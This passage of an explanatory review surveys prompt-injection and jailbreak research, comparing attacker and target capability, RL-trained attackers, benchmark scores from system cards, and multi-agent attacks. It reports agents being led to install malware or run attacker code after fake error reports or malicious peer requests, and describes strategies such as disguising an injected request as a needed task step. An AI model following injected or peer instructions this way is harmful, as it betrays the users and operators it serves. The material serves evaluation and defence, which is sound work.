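In the same test, the saved attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. The lower rate could reflect greater capability or better training. It could also be lower because participants had attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly, while nobody had yet adapted their attacks to Gemini 3 Pro.

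### The gap between attacker and target

If stronger models are also better at writing attacks, a model's own capability may matter less than how it compares with the attacker's. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested this on jailbreaks in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that these would act as attackers, and tested more than 600 pairings of an attacker with one of 29 target models. The attackers used four published methods that imitate human persuasion, and tried to get harmful answers to 50 requests. An attack counted as successful if any of up to 25 tries worked.

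Better attackers were generally more capable models, as measured by MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. More capable targets were generally harder to break, especially once they scored higher than the strongest attacker. To describe both effects at once, Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve to each target. If *a* and *t* are the attacker's and target's scores, the median curve is

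$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{success rate})=1.73\,[\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t)]-0.79,\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When the two models are equally capable, the formula gives an attack success rate of 31%. An attacker that scores 62% would succeed 9% of the time against a target that scores 80%. If the scores were reversed, the attacker would succeed 68% of the time.

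The target's training could outweigh this gap. Three Llama 2 models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 resisted much more capable attackers. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the Llama 2 models refused too readily and that Llama 3 had trained on attacks. They excluded these four models from the median curve, so it describes models with more typical safety training.

Only part of this result is likely to carry over to prompt injection. Skill at finding persuasive wording should help an attacker with both jailbreaks and injections. But a capable target can resist a jailbreak by recognizing that the request is harmful, which doesn't help when an injected instruction asks for something ordinary. The attackers also started from scratch on every request, whereas human contestants carry lessons from one scenario to the next.

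In November 2026, Google DeepMind tested the gap on prompt injection itself. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026), 16 copies of an attacking model worked together, sharing notes and their best attempts. The planted instruction asked for a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's blood pressure while the agent was booking a tutor, so a model couldn't resist just by refusing harmful content. An attack counted as successful only if the agent called the requested tool with almost exactly the requested details.

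The table shows the percentage of 100 scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 150 tries. The defending models could think at length, and the attackers couldn't see their reasoning.

| Defender | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 87 | 89 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 18 | 30 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 23 | 27 | 66 |
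| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 91 | 93 | 95 |
| GLM-5.3 | 92 | 93 | 93 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94 | 93 | 97 | 99 |

Gemini 4 Argon had the highest success rate of any attacker against every defender. Its rate was more than double that of Gemini 3.8 Flash against two of the Flash models, and it was the only attacker in the table to succeed against Argon as a defender. Kurakin and colleagues found that Argon was quicker to concentrate on promising approaches and better at making the attacker's request look like a necessary step in the user's task. With all 320 tries, it succeeded against a copy of itself in 34% of scenarios.

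However, the capability gap between attacker and defender can't explain these results alone. If it did, every model would succeed about equally often against a copy of itself, since the gap would be zero. Instead, the success rate was 83% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 18% for 3.7 Flash, 27% for 3.8 Flash and 13% for Argon. The three models from other developers are also capable, yet even the weakest attacker beat them in more than 90% of scenarios. The defender's resistance therefore mattered a great deal, and it did not follow from capability alone. It is unclear from the table how much of Argon's resistance came from capability, because Google may also have changed its training against attacks.

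The test may favor capable defenders because the planted action had nothing to do with the user's task, which gave a model that kept track of the task a good clue that something was wrong. In the Arena, by contrast, the harmful action resembled what the agent was already doing.

Attackers also did better with more information. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could read the defender's reasoning, its success rate rose from 27% to 39% against a copy of itself and from 0% to 8% against Argon. Learning from earlier scenarios helped even more. Argon succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65% of scenarios when it started with no list of strategies and didn't keep one, and in 95% when it could record what had worked and reuse it.

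Panfilov and colleagues predicted that human attackers would become less effective as models overtook them. That had not happened by the time of the Arena, where people successfully attacked all 13 models. By autumn 2026, Kurakin and colleagues judged that human red teaming was close to its limit against the newest models, especially Gemini.

### Small attackers that learn to attack

Panfilov and colleagues warned that their results might not apply to models trained specifically to attack, because general test scores would understate such a model's skill. Wallace and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-Red outperformed people on a copy of the Arena. GPT-Red started from a very capable model. Other researchers have trained attackers that are far weaker than their targets.

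In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Random attacks on a resistant target almost never succeed, so at first there is nothing to reward. Another model therefore compared each attack with the best one so far and judged which was more likely to work, so the attacker could learn from failed attempts that came closer to succeeding. The attacker had up to 260 tries at each AgentDojo case.

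| Target | User tasks completed without attack | Best fixed attack | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 39% | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48% | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 5.7% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 80% | 1.6% | 11.5% |

Of the four models tested, the two that completed the most ordinary tasks also resisted attacks best. With only four models from three developers, this is weak evidence of a trend, and Claude had an extra filter and faced only the banking tasks. The comparison between adaptive and fixed attacks is more informative. The best fixed attack worked on GPT-5 nano less than 2% of the time, while an adaptive attacker much weaker than GPT-5 nano succeeded about seven times as often.

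Learning helped the attacker more against GPT-5 nano, the harder target, than against GPT-4.1 nano. On the banking tasks, Chen and colleagues also ran the attacker without updating it, though it could still try many attacks and see which had done best. Without updates, its success rate fell from 36.6% to 19.4% on GPT-5 nano and from 97.7% to 88.3% on GPT-4.1 nano.

The trained attacker also succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign on 21.9% of a set of especially hard AgentDojo cases, compared with 3.1% for the best fixed attack. The model was also tested in the Arena, where Dziemian and colleagues placed it among the open models that were generally easier to attack. The low success rates of fixed attacks therefore overstate how well it resists an attacker who can adapt.

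Sufficiently resistant targets can stop this kind of learning altogether. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, designed a method that keeps the attacker exploring when successes are rare and gives each success more weight, but it still needs some successes to begin with. The attacker learns by comparing a group of *K* attempts at the same case, and it learns nothing if all of them fail or all of them succeed. If each attempt works with probability *s*, the chance that a group contains both outcomes is

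$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K.$$

With ten attempts per group, this is about 65% when one attack in ten works, but only 0.1% when one in 10,000 works.

*Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker with 4 billion parameters against two versions of GPT-5.6, called Luna and Terra. When trained directly against either version, the attacker never succeeded. The researchers then trained it against increasingly resistant targets, from GPT-5 nano to Luna and then Terra, moving to the next target only when the attacker could already beat it occasionally. Afterward, the attacker succeeded within ten tries in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra.

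An attacker can overcome a large gap in general capability, but it needs targets of intermediate resistance to learn from. When the attacker skipped Luna, its success rate within ten tries against Terra was 1.6%. When it began with the weaker GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-5 nano and then trained on Luna, its rate against Luna was 1.4%. A developer that sells several models of different strengths may itself provide the intermediate targets.

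The finished attacker also worked on six models it had never trained against. Its success rate within ten tries ranged from 21.8% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 95.4% for a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and was 47.3% for the newer GPT-6 Luna. The standard fixed attack worked 3.6% of the time on one of the six models and never on the other five, so a test with that attack alone would have shown almost no difference between the models.

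Further training against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 raised the attacker's success rate on that model from 35.5% to 82.3%. Meta then released version 1.3 and reported that it resisted injections better. The attacker without the extra training did succeed less often against version 1.3, in 22.0% of cases. But the attacker with the extra training succeeded in 73.9%, even though it had not trained against version 1.3.

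## Fixed test sets and developers' reported scores

Finding new attacks for every model is slow and expensive, so many published scores come from fixed test sets, which run the same saved attacks on every model and are easy to repeat. Developers report these scores in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. The cards increasingly include tests with adaptive attackers too, and the two kinds of test can rank the same models in opposite orders.

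### How a fixed hijacking test works

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the best-known example. Each test case combines a user's task, an attacker's goal and a place in the agent's tool results where the attacker's text appears. The user might ask the agent to pay a bill, while the attacker's text contains an instruction to send money to another account. When the agent stops, a program inspects the simulated bank account, inbox or calendar. It checks whether the agent completed the user's task, which gives the utility score, and whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal, which gives the attack success rate. The original release combined 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases.

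Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models, those that completed more user tasks when not under attack, tended to be easier to attack. They did not find this very surprising, because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when they tried.

Newer results on AgentDojo no longer show one trend. Xu and colleagues still found the earlier trend within the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families. But *Meta-SecAlign* reports that attacks rarely succeeded against GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, which are far more capable than any model from 2024. These models are too capable for incompetence to explain such low success rates. Familiarity with the attacks might partly explain them, since AgentDojo's standard attacks have been public for years. GPT-5 nano, for example, resisted fixed attacks far better than it resisted Chen and colleagues' trained attacker.

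Fixed tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results for known attacks hidden in data from connectors, which link a model to outside services. GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of them, GPT-5.2 resisted 97.1%, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them. OpenAI therefore added stronger attacks on search and function calling, where resistance rose from 42.3% for GPT-5.1 to 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three GPT-5.6 variants. Anthropic stopped reporting one benchmark from the security company Gray Swan because several generations of Claude had scored at or near the maximum.

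### INFUSE and the problem of scoring

*INFUSE*, published in October 2026, replaced AgentDojo's simulated services with real command-line work inside sealed containers. Its 40 tasks include fixing software and setting up servers, and its 56 attacks have goals such as stealing credentials or installing a backdoor. The researchers tested 19 models without any defense in 26,220 runs that included an attack. They scored each run twice, with GPT-4o-mini judging from the record whether the injection had influenced the agent and a program looking for concrete traces, such as stolen files.

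| Model | Attack success (model as judge) | Attack success (program) | User tasks completed, no attack | User tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 75.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 62.5% | 42.5% |

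GPT-5.4 was less than half as vulnerable as GPT-5 by the judge's count, and about three-quarters as vulnerable by the program's count. People who scored a sample of the runs without seeing the judge's verdicts found that the judge had missed some hijacks, so the judge's figure for GPT-5.4 may be too low.

Haiku 4.5 seldom did what the attacker wanted, but the share of users' tasks it completed was 22.4 percentage points lower when an attack was present. It almost never refused openly. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the work would often have succeeded, but neither attack success column would count that as a success. Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rate in the judge's column because its runs hit a spending limit and stopped early, and *INFUSE* warns against reading that score as resistance.

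Across models, attack success had a correlation of −0.28 with scores on MMLU-Pro, the test of knowledge and reasoning. This is close to the Arena's −0.31 and just as uncertain. The researchers' graph of the comparison leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. With the 16 models it includes, the 95% interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.25.

Larger models were not consistently more resistant either. The larger Llama and Gemma 3 models resisted better than the smaller ones, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did worse than the 14-billion-parameter one. Yin, Wang and colleagues had found that larger Gemma 3 models were more vulnerable when ranking search results, so the effect of size can change with the task even within one family.

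The results also depend on the harness. The agents in the main test could issue only one shell command at a time. The researchers took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had ended in a hijack and reran them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding products. Only 22.4% led to a hijack there. Some of the others would have failed on a second run in the original harness too, so the products' protective effect is probably smaller than that figure suggests. An explicit warning about injections also cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a subset of tasks and attacks chosen because agents did badly on them.

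### The benchmark in the Claude Opus 5 system card

In July 2026, Anthropic published scores for ten commercial models on the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, a newer Gray Swan test. Gray Swan built it with Anthropic, other developers, and the British and American government institutes that test AI. The attacks came from a later round of the Arena with 28 new scenarios. After removing duplicates, Anthropic selected 1,130 attacks that had worked across many models, or about 40 per scenario. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. The Fable 5 figure comes from a chart reproduced in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

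| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was testing its own models against competitors'. But the setup favored the competitors in one respect. Anthropic tested Claude without extra safeguards and the other models through their public services, which may have included some. All of the models could use extended reasoning. Anthropic also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro but warned that Gemini's result was not comparable, because contestants had attacked that model while producing the test's attacks.

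The gap between developers is larger than any gap within the Claude family. Small differences among the top scores may mean little. Anthropic describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards, yet their scores differ by 0.2 points, a third of the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.

GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, its automated attacker. Wallace and colleagues reported much larger gains on OpenAI's own tests, including one-sixth as many failures on its hardest direct injection benchmark as its best model from four months earlier. The results don't conflict, because the direct benchmark measures a different threat. But they suggest that training against one powerful attacker did little to protect against human-written indirect attacks.

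### What happens over 15 attempts

A single attempt succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time. For 15 attempts at that rate, the formula for independent attempts gives

$$1-(1-0.031)^{15}\approx 0.38.$$

The measured figure was 20.0%, about half that, because success rates differ between scenarios, as they did between tasks in CAISI's test. Suppose Sol could be hijacked in only six of the 28 scenarios, with a 14.5% chance per attempt. The average across all 28 would still be 3.1%. At least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 90% of the time in those six scenarios and never in the rest, for an average of 19%. This split is hypothetical, and other uneven patterns would also fit the results.

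The same holds for any mixture. If $p_i$ is the chance of success per attempt in scenario *i*, and $\bar p$ is the average over *n* scenarios, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^k,$$

and the two sides are equal for *k* above 1 only if every scenario has the same chance. Extra attempts add little where success is already likely, and nothing where it is impossible. If an attempt meant repeating one saved attack, differences between attacks would lower the measured figure in the same way.

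In Anthropic's own test of agents that operate a computer through the screen, all the successful attacks on Opus 5 with thinking on occurred in one of the 14 scenarios. An attacker made 200 attempts in each scenario, and 0.54% of them succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800. If the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, the same overall rate would have produced at least one success in about nine of them.

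Measured success rates fall further below the simple formula's predictions as the number of attempts grows. The Decoder reported in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100. The formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

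The average can therefore overstate or understate the risk to someone who uses an agent. A patient attacker will probably get through if the agent's job resembles one of the weak scenarios, but even hundreds of attempts with the same kind of attack may fail if it doesn't.

### The GPT-5.6 variants in reverse order

Sol, Terra and Luna are the large, middle and small versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Because they share a developer and a generation, they are about as close as commercial models get to a controlled comparison of sizes. The larger versions resisted better on the Gray Swan benchmark, but the order was reversed in the results of GPT-Red attacks that OpenAI added to its system card in August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the figures for indirect injection.

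| Test (attack success) | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-Red, indirect, per attempt | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |
| OpenAI's known attacks on search and function calling | 9.0% | 5.4% | 10.3% |

OpenAI's known attacks, in the last row, produce yet another order, with Terra the most resistant.

The different measures can't fully explain the reversal. They can affect rankings, because a model whose failures are all in a few scenarios can have a higher average failure rate per attempt and still be safer over 15 attempts. But if attempts within a scenario are independent, the inequality above implies that Luna's rate of 43.9% within 15 attempts requires an average of at least 3.8% per attempt, which is higher than Sol's 3.1%. Luna would therefore rank below Sol on the Gray Swan benchmark by either measure. Terra's minimum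 is only 2.4%, so the order of Sol and Terra might well depend on the measure.

The order of OpenAI's models under GPT-Red could be due to chance. Sol and Luna differ by 0.83 percentage points, and it would take about 3,600 independent attempts on each model for a gap that small to be statistically significant. Attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so even more would be needed. On the Gray Swan benchmark, by contrast, Luna's rate was more than twice Sol's.

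The scenarios are a less likely cause, because OpenAI based its indirect tests on scenarios similar to those in the Arena. The attackers differed much more than the scenarios did. If training taught all three variants to resist GPT-Red about equally well, size would make little difference against it. The Gray Swan attacks came from people and had already worked on several other models. A larger model might handle such unfamiliar attacks better because it understands more of the situation.

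Safeguards may also have helped Sol and Terra. OpenAI says in its system card that it serves both models with classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer. It does not list these classifiers for Luna. Anthropic tested all three models through public services, so the classifiers may have been running. They focus on sensitive domains such as cybersecurity, so they might stop an injected command to break into a system but are unlikely to stop an unwanted purchase. They also can't explain why Sol did better than Terra, since OpenAI uses them with both.

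Both sets of results probably came from the same model version, since they appeared before OpenAI introduced a new version of Sol in ChatGPT on August 6 (*GPT-5.6*, 2026, an update to the system card). Later tests of "GPT-5.6 Sol" need to specify the version, because the July version stayed in use in OpenAI's coding product.

The Gray Swan order seems more likely to hold for unfamiliar attacks. Its gaps between models are much larger, and the trained attacker built by Yin, Jin and colleagues also beat Luna far more often than it beat Terra. OpenAI's reversed order suggests that training against a particular attacker can nearly remove the differences between sizes, at least against that attacker. It is only weak evidence that greater size makes a model easier to hijack.

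### The Claude models change places too

Anthropic ran three adaptive tests of its own in addition to the Gray Swan benchmark. The figures below are for models with thinking on and no extra safeguards. The last three rows are based on single attempts.

| Test (attack success) | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 5.5% |
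| Coding | 0.56% | 0.45% | 0.31% | 7.03% |
| Operating a computer | 0.54% | 0.82% | 2.25% | 7.14% |
| Using a browser | 3.70% | 29.7% | 0.93% | 31.5% |

Sonnet 5, which is a tier below Opus 5, had the lowest attack success rate in coding and browsing but the highest of the three newer models in the other two tests. Mythos 5 was close to the best model in every test except browsing, where attacks succeeded almost a third of the time. Someone who saw only one row could conclude, depending on the row, that the higher tier was safer, that the lower tier was safer, or that they were about the same.

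For the coding test, Anthropic used Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had been trained on the test scenarios against an earlier set of models. If Opus 4.8 was in that set, its high rate partly reflects the attacker's training against it. For the browser test, professional attackers wrote injections for 129 environments. Anthropic selected environments where the agent always saw the planted text, so an agent could not look safe just because it never reached the attack.

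Turning on thinking lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. This adds to the mixed results from experiments on thinking time, and means a comparison of two models can depend on a setting that customers can change.

### Newer releases

Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported lower failure rates since July. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called the model its most robust yet on the Gray Swan benchmark. If the test had not changed, the model's failure rate within 15 attempts was below Opus 5's 2.0%.

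Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the November models, which again share one underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so it could resist some injected commands that Mythos 5.2 would follow, even though neither model is better than the other at distinguishing instructions from data.

According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported on October 7 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Its failure rates were therefore 0.01% and 2.87%, compared with 0.05% and 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models took the same test, the indirect failure rate fell by about a quarter. The true improvement would be larger if GPT-6 Sol faced a stronger attacker, and smaller if it faced easier scenarios.

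Developers also differ in what they publish. VentureBeat compared system cards for an earlier generation of models and found that Anthropic gave success rates for each kind of work and showed how they rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 without either breakdown. Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant than its predecessors but gave no absolute rates, so readers can't use its statement to compare Gemini with Claude.

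### When success rates can be compared

Two attack success rates are comparable if the models faced the same attacks in the same scenarios, with the same harness, safeguards, thinking settings, number of attempts and definition of success. Few pairs of published figures meet all these conditions. Single attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the Arena and 4.7% of the time on the earlier Gray Swan benchmark. These rates are not comparable because the Arena's figure covers every attempt contestants made, including failed experiments, while the benchmark used attacks that The Decoder describes as very strong.

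Even when everything else matches, a test set favors models that nobody attacked while its attacks were being collected. Choosing attacks that work on many models reduces this problem, but the test set may then miss weaknesses that only one model has.

Comparisons within one test are more reliable than comparisons between tests, and large differences are more reliable than small ones. Readers can reasonably conclude from Anthropic's results that Opus 5 resisted that set of attacks far better than Luna did. But Opus 5's 3.70% in the browser and Luna's 2.94% under GPT-Red come from different tests, so they don't show that Luna is the safer model.

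### How much a score near zero proves

Anthropic got its best result with auto mode, a set of safeguards that includes scanning incoming data for injections and blocking dangerous actions. With auto mode, none of the attacks in the 129 browser environments succeeded against Opus 5. Without these safeguards, the same attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time, so the zero is a result for the model and safeguards together.

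A clean result also has a statistical limit. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 129 scenarios, this limit is 2.3%, so the same attackers with the same effort could still break up to about one in 43 similar scenarios. Anthropic allowed ten attempts in each scenario. The limit would fall to 0.23% if all 1,290 attempts were independent, but the computer test showed that repeated attempts in one scenario are not, so 2.3% is the safer figure.

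Counting attacks can exaggerate the evidence in the same way if the attacks are as repetitive as the collections Zorz described. Resisting 10,000 rewordings of one trick is closer to passing one test than 10,000. Removing duplicates, as Anthropic did, helps to the extent that it catches attacks that share an idea even when their wording differs.

Such calculations don't cover attacks from outside the test set. In Wallace and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from the original Arena, but human-written attacks from the later round succeeded against Sol in 3.1% of single attempts. A model that resists every attack in one kind of work may also fail to do so in another. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding test, but in a graphical interface they succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

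Attacks in new benchmarks keep succeeding. *FrontierBreach*, a test by the security company PromptArmor, uses long business tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says no other known benchmark has broken. The company sells information about such threats, so it has an interest in finding them, but one working attack is enough to refute a claim of immunity. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes Anthropic's scores for Opus 5 and writes that preventing injection in general is impossible, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The scores support his claim about specific cases, but they can't settle whether general prevention is impossible, because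 a fixed test set contains only the cases that somebody has already thought of.

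## Experiments with malicious peer agents

In most tests so far, the attacker's text reached the agent through a web page, a file or tool output. Agents that share work can't ignore their peers as easily as those sources. In some experiments, a malicious peer requests or causes a harmful action, and in others it argues for a wrong answer.

### A peer that asks for a harmful action

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to make agents built on 18 models install malicious software. The instruction came from the user, from a document the agent looked up, or from another agent that had read such a document. Of the 18 models, 94.4% complied when the instruction came from the user, 83.3% when it came from a document, and 100% when it came from another agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, refused the instruction in a document but carried it out when it came from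 a peer. Lupinacci and colleagues concluded that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, and that safety training mainly covers exchanges between people and AI.

These are percentages of models, not of attempts. The researchers tried six wordings, with up to three runs each, and counted a model as vulnerable if any run succeeded. A model that refused 85% of the time would still have about a 95% chance of being counted as vulnerable over 18 independent runs.

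A model that usually refuses can therefore get the same label as one that never refuses. Since all 18 models have that label, the score can't show whether resistance changes with capability. The three open models with at least 70 billion parameters had resisted users and documents better than the four smaller ones. Lupinacci and colleagues write that this advantage disappears when a peer makes the request, but a score of 100% for every model would hide any advantage that remained.

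Their results for separate wordings are more informative. The table shows how many of the six wordings worked on ten of the models.

| Model | From the user | From a document | From a peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
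| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Across all 18 models, the attack worked for about 81% of model and wording combinations when it came from a peer, 74% when it came from the user and 58% when it came from a document. The average difference between peers and users is small because many models obeyed almost everyone, but the difference is large for the most cautious models, such as the two Claude models and Llama 4.

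GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each resisted two more wordings of the user's request than smaller models from the same family did. Only GPT-4o kept that advantage when the request came from a peer agent. This is some evidence that greater capability helps less against peers, but with six wordings per model, a difference of one or two could easily be chance.

### Trust or obedience to an assigned role?

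The agent that received the peer's request had been told that other agents would invoke it to complete specific operations. Its job was to do what they asked securely. In the terms of Anthropic's constitution, the requesting agent was acting as its user. An instruction hierarchy would not have helped, because the request came from an agent that was entitled to make it. The receiving agent should have refused because installing malicious software is harmful, whoever asks.

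The attacks that Lupinacci and colleagues compared differed in wording as well as source, although the researchers say that only trust between agents changed. The versions from users and documents surrounded the command with urgent, manipulative text, while the peer agent passed on the bare command. A model may have refused the manipulative versions because the pressure looked suspicious and accepted the bare command because it looked like routine work.

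A smaller test suggests that the framing matters. The researchers gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a narrow tool for checking network connections, and attached the malicious command to a legitimate request. All three models ran the command when it came from a user or a document, along with the manipulative text. When a peer passed it on without that text, all three carried out the legitimate request but not the command. When the researchers replaced the tool with one that could run other programs, all three obeyed the peer again. A peer's request was more dangerous in one setting and less dangerous in another, which suggests that models don't simply trust peers more.

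### An honest peer that passes on a false report

A peer can also cause harm unknowingly, without asking for anything. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, studied systems in which a coordinating agent decides which agent acts next, based on the others' reports. They planted a fake error report in a file or web page. The agent that read it passed it on, and the coordinator, trying to fix the apparent error, had another agent run the attacker's program. They call this control-flow hijacking, because the attacker changes the order in which agents act.

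Existing forms of indirect injection succeeded at most 1% of the time in the same systems. A false error report succeeded far more often, probably because coordinators have to respond to errors to be useful. The table shows how often the false error report succeeded with four backbone models in AutoGen, an open-source framework for building such systems. Each figure is an average over three ways of coordinating the agents.

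| Location of the planted text | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File on the user's computer | 93% | 58% | 81% | 8% |
| Web page that leads to a file | 65% | 95% | 80% | 44% |
| Single web page | 31% | 29% | 21% | 2% |
| Picture of a web page | 32% | 33% | 56% | 3% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was easier to hijack than the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash in all four tests. GPT-4o was much more vulnerable than GPT-4o mini to the planted file, but much less vulnerable to the web page that led to such a file.

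Simple incompetence doesn't explain Flash's low rates. Flash read harmless files and web pages about as reliably as Pro did. It was also able and willing to run malicious code, doing so in 41% of cases when the user asked directly, compared with 37% for Pro. Flash may instead have been less inclined to treat an error report as a problem to solve. If so, Pro's greater resourcefulness makes it a better agent but also made it easier to mislead.

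Refusal training may not help much here. GPT-4o never carried out the user's direct request to run malicious code and refused outright 72% of the time, but the attack using the planted file still succeeded in 93% of cases. In another run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program. A different agent then wrote one as an example, with a warning not to run it, and a third agent ran it.

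Triedman and colleagues also used another framework, CrewAI, to vary the coordinator's model separately from the other agents' model. They tested four attacks, two that gave the attacker control of the computer and two that stole data. With GPT-4o as the coordinator, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on average, against 28% with GPT-4o mini. The stronger coordinator was more vulnerable in seven of the eight matched comparisons. Changing the other agents' model had a smaller and less consistent effect. Attacks succeeded 35% of the time when those agents used GPT-4o and 40% with GPT-4o mini.

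The researchers suggest that more advanced coordinators carry out multi-step attacks more reliably. If so, the difference is mainly in how often coordinators complete the attacker's task, not in how often they adopt it. Two models from one developer can't establish a general trend, but the result does show that a system's vulnerability can depend on which agent gets the stronger model.

### BAD-ACTS and the same-model confound

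*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) introduced BAD-ACTS, a benchmark that tests teams of agents with one malicious member. Each of its five simulated teams has a different job: planning travel, assisting a user, writing financial articles, writing software or debating a question. The malicious agent is told to keep playing its normal role while getting the others to carry out one of 238 harmful actions, such as deleting files or sending an unauthorized message. It can't perform the action itself.

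Attacks succeeded more often with larger models. The success rate rose from 67.6% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 81.7% with the 70-billion-parameter one, and from 62.4% with GPT-4o mini to 75.5% with GPT-4.1. Nöther and colleagues also found that models with higher-quality output tended to be more vulnerable.

But the malicious agent always used the same model as its victims, so each step up in capability strengthened both sides. Let *S*(*a*, *t*) be the success rate for an attacker of capability *a* and a target of capability *t*. When both have capability *c*, the change in success as *c* rises is

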